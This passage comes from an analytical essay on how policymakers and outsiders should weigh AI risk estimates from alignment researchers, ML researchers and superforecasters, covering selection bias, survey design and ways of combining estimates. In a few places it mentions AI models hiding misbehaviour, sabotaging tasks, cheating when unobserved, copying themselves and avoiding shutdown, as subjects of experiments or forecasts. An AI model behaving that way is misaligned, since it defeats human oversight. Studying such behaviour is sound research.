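3. Superforecasters have the best record on short-term questions.
4. Outsiders should therefore adopt superforecasters' estimates.

A participant in an online discussion of the tournament wrote that everyone should revise their views on AI risk because superforecasters predict better than specialists.

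Ezra Karger, whose institute ran the tournament, is less sure that the skill carries over. He told Rodriguez and Harris that a good record in geopolitics is a reason to trust superforecasters in ordinary times, but that there is reason to prefer the experts if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it. He added that there is very little research on whether anyone forecasts rare events well.

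Superforecasters' defenders can reply that people without practice in probabilities do worse. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, and put it at about 15%. A superforecaster probably wouldn't consider a 15% chance of extinction optimistic. Skill with probabilities is a good reason to have superforecasters help alignment researchers put numbers on their beliefs, but it doesn't make superforecasters' own beliefs about alignment better informed.

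### Combine all the groups

1. Each group has knowledge or skill that the others lack.
2. The groups make different mistakes, so combining their estimates cancels some of them.
3. Outsiders should therefore combine the estimates, giving each group appropriate weight.

Lewis holds a version of this view, and Warren Hatch of Good Judgment recommends using forecasters and experts together. Lewis imagines that Adam is 80% sure a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. A bystander who knows only that they are equally good at identifying trees should say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%, since neither has more reason than the bystander to blame the other for the disagreement.

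The same reasoning applies when more is at stake. Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) describes two equally good doctors who have studied the same patient. One gives theory A a 65% chance of explaining the illness, and the other gives it 35%. If theory A calls for an excruciating treatment, the first doctor can't reasonably order it while admitting that the colleague's judgement has just as much support. Elga adds the case of two equally good judges of horse races. If one were entitled to be 70% confident of being right in every disagreement, after enough races that judge could be almost certain of being the better one without learning which horses had won.

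In all these examples, the people considered each other equals beforehand. Under Elga's rule, someone who had expected an adviser to be right in 80% of such disputes should give the adviser's side a probability of 80%. The rule therefore doesn't require outsiders to average the views of three groups whose competence is unequal or unknown. They still have to judge how much each group knows, which they hoped to avoid.

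Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out another difficulty. Many philosophers reject the equal-weight rule, so anyone who accepts it should, by that same rule, become less confident in it. Lewis admits this is awkward and exempts the rule from itself.

Combining estimates can also count some opinions twice. Suppose a third person, Charlie, independently gives the oak 40%. The three private judgements average 53%. If Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam, the average comes to 60%, because it now includes half of Adam's opinion again. A commenter on Lewis's essay described unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another, each person mixing their own observation with the average so far. The more they deferred to the crowd, the more slowly the average approached the true weight. Lewis recommends that people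 report what they would think on their own evidence separately from what they believe after considering everyone else's views. When a survey respondent gives a single number, readers usually can't tell which of the two it is.

### Defer to none and judge the arguments

1. No group's estimate is good evidence of how hard alignment is.
2. Outsiders can judge the arguments well enough to do without one.
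3. Outsiders should therefore form their own estimates.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued against Lewis's kind of modesty. "AI as Normal Technology" accepts something like the first premise, at least for probabilities of extinction.

Outsiders' ability to judge the arguments is more doubtful. Lewis compares them to a student who learns in an introductory economics course that a minimum wage must hurt low-paid workers, because employers will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less. Economists all know this argument and still disagree about the minimum wage, so they must know other things that matter. A reader who has just learned that people can always switch a computer off, or that any capable system would try to stop them, is in the same position as the student.

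Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, gives arguments a larger role than Lewis does. He thinks what people should believe depends on the original evidence and on what others make of it. A mathematician with a valid proof should become slightly less confident if a colleague isn't convinced, but the proof remains very strong evidence. Other people's opinions matter more as more people reach them independently. Since opinions about alignment are far from independent, on Kelly's view the arguments still carry considerable weight. But nobody has a proof about alignment, and people benefit from judging the arguments themselves only if they judge them well.

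Nobody can choose whom to defer to without first judging some of the arguments. In one of Elga's examples, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and Ann doesn't count Beth as an equally good judge because she thinks Beth is also wrong about related matters, such as whether people have souls. Elga welcomes this result, since otherwise people might have to suspend judgement on everything controversial. The result is less welcome for alignment, because it leads to the problem Nguyen described, in which readers on each side defer to people who already agree with them.

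The most defensible position is that outsiders should defer to different groups on parts of the problem, but not on the whole. They can trust alignment researchers about which methods have failed and ML researchers about how training works, and consult superforecasters on how governments might react. No group has earned more than partial deference on whether people will solve the problem in time.

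### What an unselected group would need

Outsiders could avoid much of this if they could ask a group free of selection. Its members would need:

- enough knowledge of alignment and machine learning to judge the problem
- a reason for acquiring that knowledge that had nothing to do with their opinion of the danger
- no tendency to leave the group after reaching one conclusion instead of another
- no income, friendships or reputation that depended on the answer
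- a survey that everyone answered and that published every answer

None of the three groups meets all these conditions, and the first two are very hard to meet together. Learning the subject takes hundreds of hours, and people rarely spend that long on a problem they consider imaginary. The formula for gradual selection gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose that opinions start with a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, and that studying changes nobody's mind. Suppose also that before each further 100 hours of voluntary study, a person who assigns double the odds is 7% more likely to continue (k = 0.1).

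| Hours of voluntary study | Median among those who got that far |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 500 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 33% |

The best-informed people in this example have by far the highest estimates, although nothing they learned affected their opinion. If sceptics were more likely to keep reading, the median would fall instead. It would stay at 5% only if people's opinions had no effect on whether they kept reading.

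People with no stake in the answer, such as a career in AI, are easy to find, but they don't know enough. Members of the public who were surveyed, for example, sharply lowered their estimates of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 once they saw the odds of other rare events. Their median had begun at 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts', Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list of comparisons, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. These people had no settled probability for the survey to measure.

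Selection can also operate within a group. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't join the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and they wouldn't enjoy forecasting them. He also suggested that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting, though this concerned him less because the experts' figures matched those in earlier studies. Both effects would have narrowed the gap between the groups, since the superforecasters who took part would be more worried than superforecasters in general, and the experts who took part less worried than experts in general.

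### Unequal biases

Even if every group is biased, it doesn't follow that outsiders should ignore them all or weight them all equally, because biases differ in size and direction.

Suppose that a perfect reading of the evidence would give a probability of 10%. One group is biased upwards by 0.5 in log-odds and says 15%. Another is biased downwards by 3 and says 0.55%. An outsider who averages the two in log-odds gets 3.1%, which is too low by 1.25, two and a half times the error of the less biased group. An outsider who ignores both groups has to rely on their own guess, which is based on less knowledge and may also have been biased by films, friends and newspapers.

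Outsiders often have some idea which group is more biased, and that justifies unequal weights even when nobody can measure the biases exactly. For example, the survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had a 56% response rate, compared with 10% in AI Impacts' latest round, so non-response could have biased the AI Impacts results much more. Without any such evidence, equal weights would make sense.

### Why headcount misleads

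ML researchers' greater numbers are a reason to give them more weight to the extent that they judge independently. Elga thinks that if 99 people as good at arithmetic as you independently get a different answer from yours, you should become extremely confident in theirs. But Kelly warns that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

Kelly takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Both groups had evidently been influenced by their teachers. Students who adopt a good teacher's view may be more reliable than they would be on their own, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion.

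A standard formula shows how much agreement is worth when people share sources. Suppose n people's errors all have the same variance, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The variance of the group's average error is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one person's error. Among independent people it would be 1/n times. The number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate is therefore

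effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 300 people and a correlation of 0.5, this is 300/150.5, or about two.

| Correlation between errors | 30 people | 300 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 75 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

As a group grows, its effective number of independent judgments approaches but never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between members' judgments. At a correlation of 0.1, asking 3,000 people instead of 300 adds almost nothing. The thousands of replies to AI Impacts' surveys show precisely what ML researchers think, but they don't make the researchers' shared assumptions any more likely to be true.

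Nobody knows r for any of the three groups. A wide range of answers doesn't prove that r is low, because a shared error shifts all the answers without changing their spread. Alignment researchers could give answers from 2% to 96% that are all too high because of an assumption they learned from the same few writers. Superforecasters who have discussed the same questions for years could share an assumption that makes all their answers too low.

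The formula also gives the best reason to consult more than one group. Suppose there are three groups of 300 people, and errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group but are unrelated across groups. The combined average would be as accurate as the average of about six independent people. Adding 600 more members to one group would leave its effective number at about two. In practice, the groups' errors are partly related because everyone reads some of the same news, so the gain from consulting more groups would be smaller.

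### People who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are probably the best-known people to speak against their own interest about AI. They built much of modern machine learning, and both became publicly worried about it in 2023, after decades in the field. Hinton left Google that year to speak freely. Neither had entered the field because he feared AI, and both had reason to believe their life's work was beneficial.

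When eminent ML researchers become worried late in their careers, their worry is stronger evidence that alignment is hard than the worry of people who have just entered alignment research, because it is less expected if alignment is easy. Suppose 95% of new alignment researchers would be worried if alignment were hard and 85% if it were easy. Learning that one of them is worried then multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by only 95/85, or about 1.1. Suppose also that 10% of eminent ML researchers would become worried late in their careers if alignment were hard, but only 2% if it were easy. If an outsider picks one of these eminent researchers at random and finds that they have become worried, the odds should rise fivefold.

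Outsiders get a skewed sample of ML researchers' opinions because journalists report the ones who become alarmed. If 100 eminent researchers make up their minds independently, the chance that at least one becomes worried is almost 100% if alignment is hard and still 87% if it is easy. News that some famous researcher has become worried therefore multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by only about 1.15. The useful evidence is how many of the 100 changed their minds, and in which direction.

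Choosing the list in advance would reduce this problem. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who doesn't share their alarm. Finding that two of the three winners are alarmed is more informative than citing two alarmed people from the newspapers, but three people who have known each other for decades are a tiny and hardly independent sample.

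Both men said that recent systems had led them to expect machines more capable than people much sooner than before. That is a good reason to worry more about the overall risk, but it is mainly evidence about timing and only indirect evidence about how hard alignment is. Bengio also now leads a non-profit that works on safe AI, so his present warnings go against his interests less clearly than his first ones did.

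An outsider might ask why the later Hinton deserves more trust than the earlier one, who was already a leading expert. Elga thinks people should give their own past opinions less weight if their views on surrounding questions have changed dramatically since. That may explain why Hinton discounts what he used to think, but an outsider who shares neither set of views needs another reason. The best one is that the later Hinton had seen what newer systems could do.

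Some people have moved the other way. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, proved well-known theorems suggesting that ideally rational agents tend to seek power. He later argued that we can learn little from them about the systems developers actually train, though few people outside the field heard about this. By the same standard, his change of view is testimony against interest, because it weakened his best-known argument that alignment is hard.

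The 2022 tournament avoided the publicity problem because the organisers recorded everyone's answers before and after the discussions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. He was cautious about why the experts' estimate fell. The superforecasters may have persuaded them, or news that people were paying more attention to AI safety may have reassured them. The drop was statistically significant only if each forecast counted as independent, which is doubtful after months of group discussion. Even so, counting well-known converts could give the wrong impression of which way informed people are moving.

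### Whether opposite biases bound the truth

Even if alignment researchers are selected for worry and ML researchers for optimism, the truth may not lie between their estimates. Karger warns that people who see a range of forecasts tend to assume it contains the right answer, and he doesn't think anyone knows that it does.

The tournament's questions about technology show how its forecasts can fail. The superforecasters predicted that the most expensive AI training run would cost $35 million by 2024, and the experts predicted about $65 million. Karger expected both figures to prove too low. The actual price of green hydrogen was well above both groups' predictions.

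Two groups with opposite biases can still both err in the same direction if they share a mistake. Suppose the evidence, read correctly, supports a 30% chance that alignment fails. Both groups wrongly assume that developers will notice the early signs of failure, which lowers everyone's estimate by 2 in log-odds. Selection then raises the alignment researchers' estimate by 1 and lowers the ML researchers' by 0.5. The alignment researchers say 14% and the ML researchers say 3.4%, so a reader who trusted the range between them would rule out the correct answer. If both groups had instead exaggerated how often trained systems develop goals of their own, the correct answer could lie below both estimates.

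The range contains the truth only if the shared mistake is smaller than the selection bias that works against it. In this example, the alignment researchers' upward bias would have had to be at least 2. Outsiders can't check this by comparing the groups' estimates, because a shared mistake moves both equally.

A range of estimates is still useful for testing decisions. The economist Matt Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to study whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, and his results depended heavily on which group's figures he used. Karger thinks this kind of test is the most useful application of the forecasts. If a policy makes sense under either group's estimate, the choice between the groups matters much less.

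Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. It would lower the risk by 0.3 percentage points on the experts' estimate of 3%, or by 0.038 points on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. If a government considers a reduction of 0.02 points worth the measure's cost, it can go ahead without deciding whom to believe. If an equally effective but more expensive measure had to lower the risk by 0.1 points to be worth its cost, only the experts' estimate would justify it. A minister who adopted it should admit that the decision depends on trusting the experts.

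## How studies could reduce selection

Ministers would have to take less on trust if researchers collected estimates in ways that reduced selection. No design removes all five filters (entry, survival, invitation, response and publicity), and the design outsiders would learn most from is by far the most expensive.

### Pursuing the people who don't reply

AI Impacts already has a good list of ML researchers, but nine in ten of them don't answer. Writing to more people wouldn't help, since the extra replies would come from the same sort of people who already answer. It would be better to write to fewer people and try harder to get each of them to reply.

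Suppose a survey team emails 1,000 ML researchers chosen at random and 100 answer. As in the December 2024 round, 51% of them give a risk estimate of 10% or more. Because the other 900 haven't answered, the share among all ML researchers could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. The team then draws 150 of the 900 at random and spends most of the budget on them. It telephones, offers $500, and finally asks for an answer to a single question. If 120 reply, they represent 72% of all ML researchers, and only 18% remain unknown. If 30% of the 120 give 10% or more, the share among all ML researchers lies between about 27% and 45%, give or take sampling error.

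Drawing names at random from a full list removes selection by invitation, and following up with people who don't respond removes most selection by response. Neither step removes selection by who enters the field and who stays in it. The researchers would get an accurate account of what the profession thinks, including the many members who have hardly thought about alignment.

### How the Forecasting Research Institute recruits its panel

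Researchers who can't pursue non-respondents this way can correct for non-response afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers questions about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It listed highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at think tanks, and added people from TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Invitees could recommend others, and the form asked for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, a precaution other surveys could easily copy. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and 339 completed at least one of the first three.

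The institute knew enough about its invitees to compare them with respondents. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as other invitees. The institute defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff at the top AI laboratories were about 40% as likely to respond as other invitees. These gaps may be wider than in AI Impacts' surveys because LEAP requires a much larger commitment.

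To correct for this, the institute weights respondents so that the panel matches the invitees on age, gender, continent, education, experience, employment at a top laboratory and ties to effective altruism. Weighting cut the share with such ties from 28% to 12% and hardly changed the results. That is reassuring, but weights can correct only for recorded characteristics. If, among people with no ties to effective altruism, those who are worried reply more often than those who are calm, the weighted answers will still be too high.

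Experts and superforecasters largely agreed on most of the panel's early questions, which concerned AI's progress and adoption. The four kinds of expert also barely differed from one another. Recruiting from lists may have produced a more typical set of experts than the 2022 tournament's open call did, or people may disagree less about electricity use in 2030 than about extinction. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the panel the tournament's questions.

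### Asking people before they enter the field

Researchers could survey first-year graduate students in computer science, so that the sample includes future alignment researchers who have not yet chosen a speciality. They would ask the same people every two years how difficult they thought alignment was and what they were working on, including those who had left the field.

If 1% of 10,000 students later took up alignment, there would be 100 entrants. If a student who gives double the odds is 26% more likely to enter, the entrants' average would start about 0.74 above the other students' in log-odds. Chance would typically move the average of 100 people by only 0.15, so the researchers would almost certainly detect the gap. But they would have to wait five years or more for the result.

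Fellowship programmes could provide a quicker answer. An independent team would collect applicants' estimates before the programme made its decisions, then compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed. The two groups should start out much alike, so a later difference would show how the fellowship changed people's opinions. The programme must not see the estimates, because applicants would otherwise write what they thought the judges wanted to read.

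Both designs separate selection from learning, but not learning from motivated reasoning.

LEAP already does part of this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel updated an earlier forecast for the first time in its eighth round. But its experts had an average of 12 years' experience when they joined, which is far too late for a "before" measurement. Drop-out is also a problem, since the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds.

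### Paying ML researchers to study alignment

The most informative study would assign people to learn about alignment regardless of their interest in it. Severin Field did this with ML researchers, but for less than five minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration lasted eight weeks, but the organisers chose its 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants because they disagreed, so it cannot show what a typical informed person believes.

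The Forecasting Research Institute's study offers some lessons for a longer one. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, so a new study should set the same hours for everyone. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates, which is a reason to include experiments. Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds, so participants should work mostly alone. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public. News could have the same effect during any study, and detecting it would require a control group.

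**Sample.** The organisers draw names at random from a list of recent conference authors and offer each person six months of paid, full-time study on a topic chosen by lottery. They publish the five possible topics in advance. They recruit 200 people, and the lottery assigns 100 to alignment and 100 to the other four topics, such as weather prediction or faster chips. People with a special interest in alignment would have less reason to accept than if the offer were for alignment alone, because they would have only an even chance of studying it. Before the offers are made, everyone on the list answers a short paid questionnaire, so the organisers can later check whether the people who accepted were unusual. At $75,000 each, the participants would cost $15 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.1 million over two years for the institute's expert panel.

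Participants spend the first two months reading. Alignment researchers who expect the problem to be very hard choose half the material, and technically qualified sceptics choose the other half. Each side also picks a reply to the other's best piece. Participants then spend three months repeating published experiments, including some in which a model learned to hide its misbehaviour and some in which supervision worked. In the final month, they question researchers from both sides and write an assessment. If they instead worked in fixed groups of ten, and errors within each group had a correlation of 0.1, the 100 participants would provide only about as much information as 53 independent ones.

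**Measures.** At the start, at the end and two years later, participants estimate the probability that alignment fails, assuming that developers build systems far more capable than people by a stated year. They give a separate risk estimate and predict the results of a dozen alignment experiments due within a year. They also write the best argument for each side, and judges try to tell these arguments from those written by real supporters. All answers are anonymous, and nobody's pay depends on them. If an individual's log-odds typically move by about 1.2 over six months, whatever the reason, groups of 100 would give the organisers a four in five chance of detecting an average effect of 0.5, roughly the difference between 10% and 15%.

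To limit drop-out, the organisers hold back a third of the pay until the final questionnaire and also pay people who quit early to answer it. They analyse everyone as a member of the group the lottery assigned them to. If 15 of the 100 people studying alignment didn't answer the final questionnaire, and their estimates would have averaged 2 lower in log-odds than the others', the measured effect would be 0.3 too high. The organisers would need to lose far fewer people than that.

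| Alignment group compared with controls | What an outsider should conclude |
|---|---|
| Estimates rise to about the level of alignment researchers' | Learning explains most of the gap between the professions, and the alignment researchers' estimate needs little discount for selection |
| Estimates rise part of the way | The outsider can discount the rest of the gap |
| Estimates hardly change | The gap comes mainly from who enters and stays, and deserves little weight |
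| Estimates fall | Selection is stronger than the gap suggests, and even the ML researchers' estimate may be too high |
| The average stays the same but answers spread out | The material persuades people in opposite directions, and the average hides this |

Suppose an outsider starts with the ML researchers' figure of 10%, and six months of study closes half the gap, in log-odds, to the summit attendees' 25%. The outsider's figure would then be about 16%.

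This design removes most selection by entry, and also selection by publicity if the organisers commit in advance to publishing everything. It misses people who would never leave their jobs for six months, including many at the leading AI companies. Participants could also absorb a mistake that runs through the whole literature. Their predictions about experiments offer a partial check. If the participants who became more worried also predicted the results better than the rest, their worry deserves more weight.

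Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence the 2023 participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so this study could test whether that much time leads to agreement among people who hadn't already taken sides.

### Weighting experts by test scores

Researchers can give more weight to participants who do well on a test, instead of changing who takes part. The best-known method is risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model, which scientists used on Montserrat after the island's volcano became active in 1995. Experts answer test questions to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, they give a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The truth should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's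 range about one time in ten.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

C = P(χ² > 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

- N is the number of test questions.
- pᵢ is the share of true answers that should fall in each of the four intervals the expert's three values create: 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
- sᵢ is the share that did fall there.
- χ² is a random quantity with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

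An expert's weight is C multiplied by a score for giving narrow ranges, so nobody can win by answering "between zero and a billion". Experts whose C falls below a cutoff get no weight at all. With ten questions, and with hits and misses split evenly between high and low, the scores are:

| Ranges that missed the truth | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.55 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

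If their ranges were equally narrow, the expert with no misses would count about 300 times as much as the one with six.

For alignment, the test questions could come from unpublished experiments. Experts might estimate how often a model trained in a certain way sabotages a task, or how long a team needs to find a goal planted in a model. The method removes none of the five filters, but it gives little weight to worried or complacent experts unless they also know how current models behave.

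The value of weighting estimates by accuracy on test questions depends on whether skill at those questions carries over to the real one. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to views on long-run risks, so weighting by accuracy would probably have changed the combined estimate little. Test questions about alignment experiments might work better, because they are closer to the subject.

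When the answers aren't yet known, researchers can score people on how well they predict one another's forecasts, as the tournament's organisers did. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose assigning top forecasters at random to separate teams, each of which predicts the other's median. Participants get feedback within days, even on questions that won't resolve for decades. The researchers call such scores a silver standard and advise treating them with caution. The scores don't correct for selection, because if everyone on both teams has the same bias, a forecaster who shares it is the most likely to score well.

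### Narrow technical claims

Researchers could also ask about claims that an experiment can settle, instead of asking about catastrophe. For example, they could ask whether a model that developers penalise for the cheating they catch will cheat less when nobody can catch it. An alignment researcher and a sceptic can write down their predictions, run the experiment and check them against the same result, whatever drew them to the subject.

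Selection can still influence which experiments people run, so each side should choose half of them. A result from a weak system also doesn't establish what a far more capable one would do. Karger and colleagues recommend using clusters of early signs that are closely related to the distant outcome but not to one another, so that several together are more informative than any one alone.

The adversarial collaboration showed that such signs may do little to resolve the disagreement. Its participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. The best one was about AI models copying themselves and avoiding being switched off. Participants' forecasts implied that its answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The questions that mattered most to the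 concerned group tended to be about alignment, while those that mattered most to sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. An alignment experiment could therefore change concerned people's minds without changing sceptics' minds.

### Official panels and government nominees

Governments also get expert advice from international panels, which have their own forms of selection. The countries at the 2023 summit in Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). Under the UK government's procedures, the chair appoints the writers and senior advisers, while governments nominate an advisory panel. Many nominees are officials. Only four of the 31 people named are listed as professors or academics in the membership list that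 accompanies the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, updated in July 2025. The US nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, and the United States is not among the 29 countries in the 2026 edition.

The nominees have limited influence, since Bengio says they gave "technical feedback only". His choice of writers, as chair, matters much more. He has been publicly worried about AI since 2023, so a sceptic may suspect that he picked people who share his concern, but the report names its contributors, so readers can check.

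The UN invited people to apply for its scientific panel on AI. Its *Open Call for Candidates* offered no pay and allowed at most two members from any one nationality or employer. More than 2,600 people applied. Three UN bodies reviewed them, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The UN says it judged candidates on expertise, discipline, geography and gender, with "due consideration" to nominations from member states. Members must disclose their interests, and the UN doesn't review the panel's findings.

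Having governments nominate experts adds another filter at the invitation stage. Officials tend to know people who already advise them, and they can pass over anyone whose views would embarrass the government. A government courting AI companies may prefer a calm expert, while one preparing strict laws may prefer a worried one. With some thirty governments choosing, these preferences may partly cancel out. But nearly all the governments will favour people who work comfortably with officials, which probably keeps out those with the most extreme views on either side.

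*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended giving the technical work to experts with no direct ties to government or industry. That would keep out government and industry interests, but also many of the people who have worked on the newest systems. The limit on members of the same nationality has a similar drawback, since a few countries do most of the advanced work, but it makes it less likely that all the experts learned the subject from the same teachers.

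The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, comes from a UN panel whose members elected Yoshua Bengio as one of their two chairs. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so if the two reports agree, policymakers shouldn't count them as two independent opinions.

Academic panels select people too. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered, and answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts, 269 of whom had at least two years' professional experience in AI risk. That is a sensible requirement for ranking risks, but it excludes nearly everyone who looked at the subject and decided it wasn't worth two years of work, and more rounds of questions can't correct for their absence.

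### Combining the estimates

Even when researchers collect estimates carefully, someone has to combine them, and the method they use affects the result. With illustrative estimates of 30% for alignment researchers, 3% for ML researchers and 0.38% for superforecasters, the arithmetic mean is 11.1%. Averaging the log-odds (−0.85, −3.48 and −5.57) gives −3.30, which converts to 3.6%.

| Weights: alignment, ML, superforecasters | Arithmetic mean | Log-odds average |
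|---|---|---|
| equal | 11.1% | 3.6% |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 15.8% | 6.4% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 8.4% | 2.1% |
| 50%, 50%, 0 | 16.5% | 10.3% |
| 0, 50%, 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Depending on the weights, the same three estimates can produce anything from 1.1% to 16.5%, and none of the weights is absurd. An analyst can also weight the groups unequally without saying so. For example, counting technical and governance researchers as two separate groups, both at 30%, and weighting all four groups equally gives the figures in the second row.

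The two methods suit different beliefs about why the groups disagree. If exactly one group is right and each is equally likely to be that one, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability. If all three have interpreted the same evidence imperfectly, averaging the log-odds makes more sense. The superforecasters hardly affect the arithmetic mean, because the 30% supplies 10 of its 11.1 points. The log-odds average can depend too heavily on one extreme estimate. If the superforecasters said one in a million instead of 0.38%, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 11.0%, while the log-odds average would fall from 3.6% to 0.24%.

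A combined figure should therefore be reported with the figures it combines, and preferably with a second combined figure that uses different weights. If the minister would decide differently at 3.6% than at 11.1%, the decision depends on the choice of method, and the minister ought to know that.

### What to ask about a quoted figure

Even careful organisations can misdescribe a number. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its LEAP panel to predict what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average prediction was 23%. The institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different, because a member could be sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid progress" and also sure that those people would be wrong. The institute changed its wording after a reader called titotal explained the error.

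Before relying on an expert's figure, a reader or policymaker should ask:

- What event does it describe, by what date, and on what assumptions?
- How much of it depends on alignment failing, and how much on timing and politics?
- Is it one person's view, a mean or a median, and how widely did the answers vary?
- Who decided whom to ask, and what share of those people answered?
- Had they studied alignment, and what did they think before they began?
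- Did they work the number out for themselves, or move it towards their colleagues' estimates?
- What result in the next two years would change it, and by how much?

Hardly anyone can answer the question about earlier opinions yet. The others can be answered by reading the survey carefully or talking briefly with the expert. Officials should disregard a figure when they can't find out from its source what event it describes or who was asked. If they commission their own survey, they should pay for follow-up of non-respondents before a larger sample. They should also ask separately for the probability that alignment fails and the probability of catastrophe.
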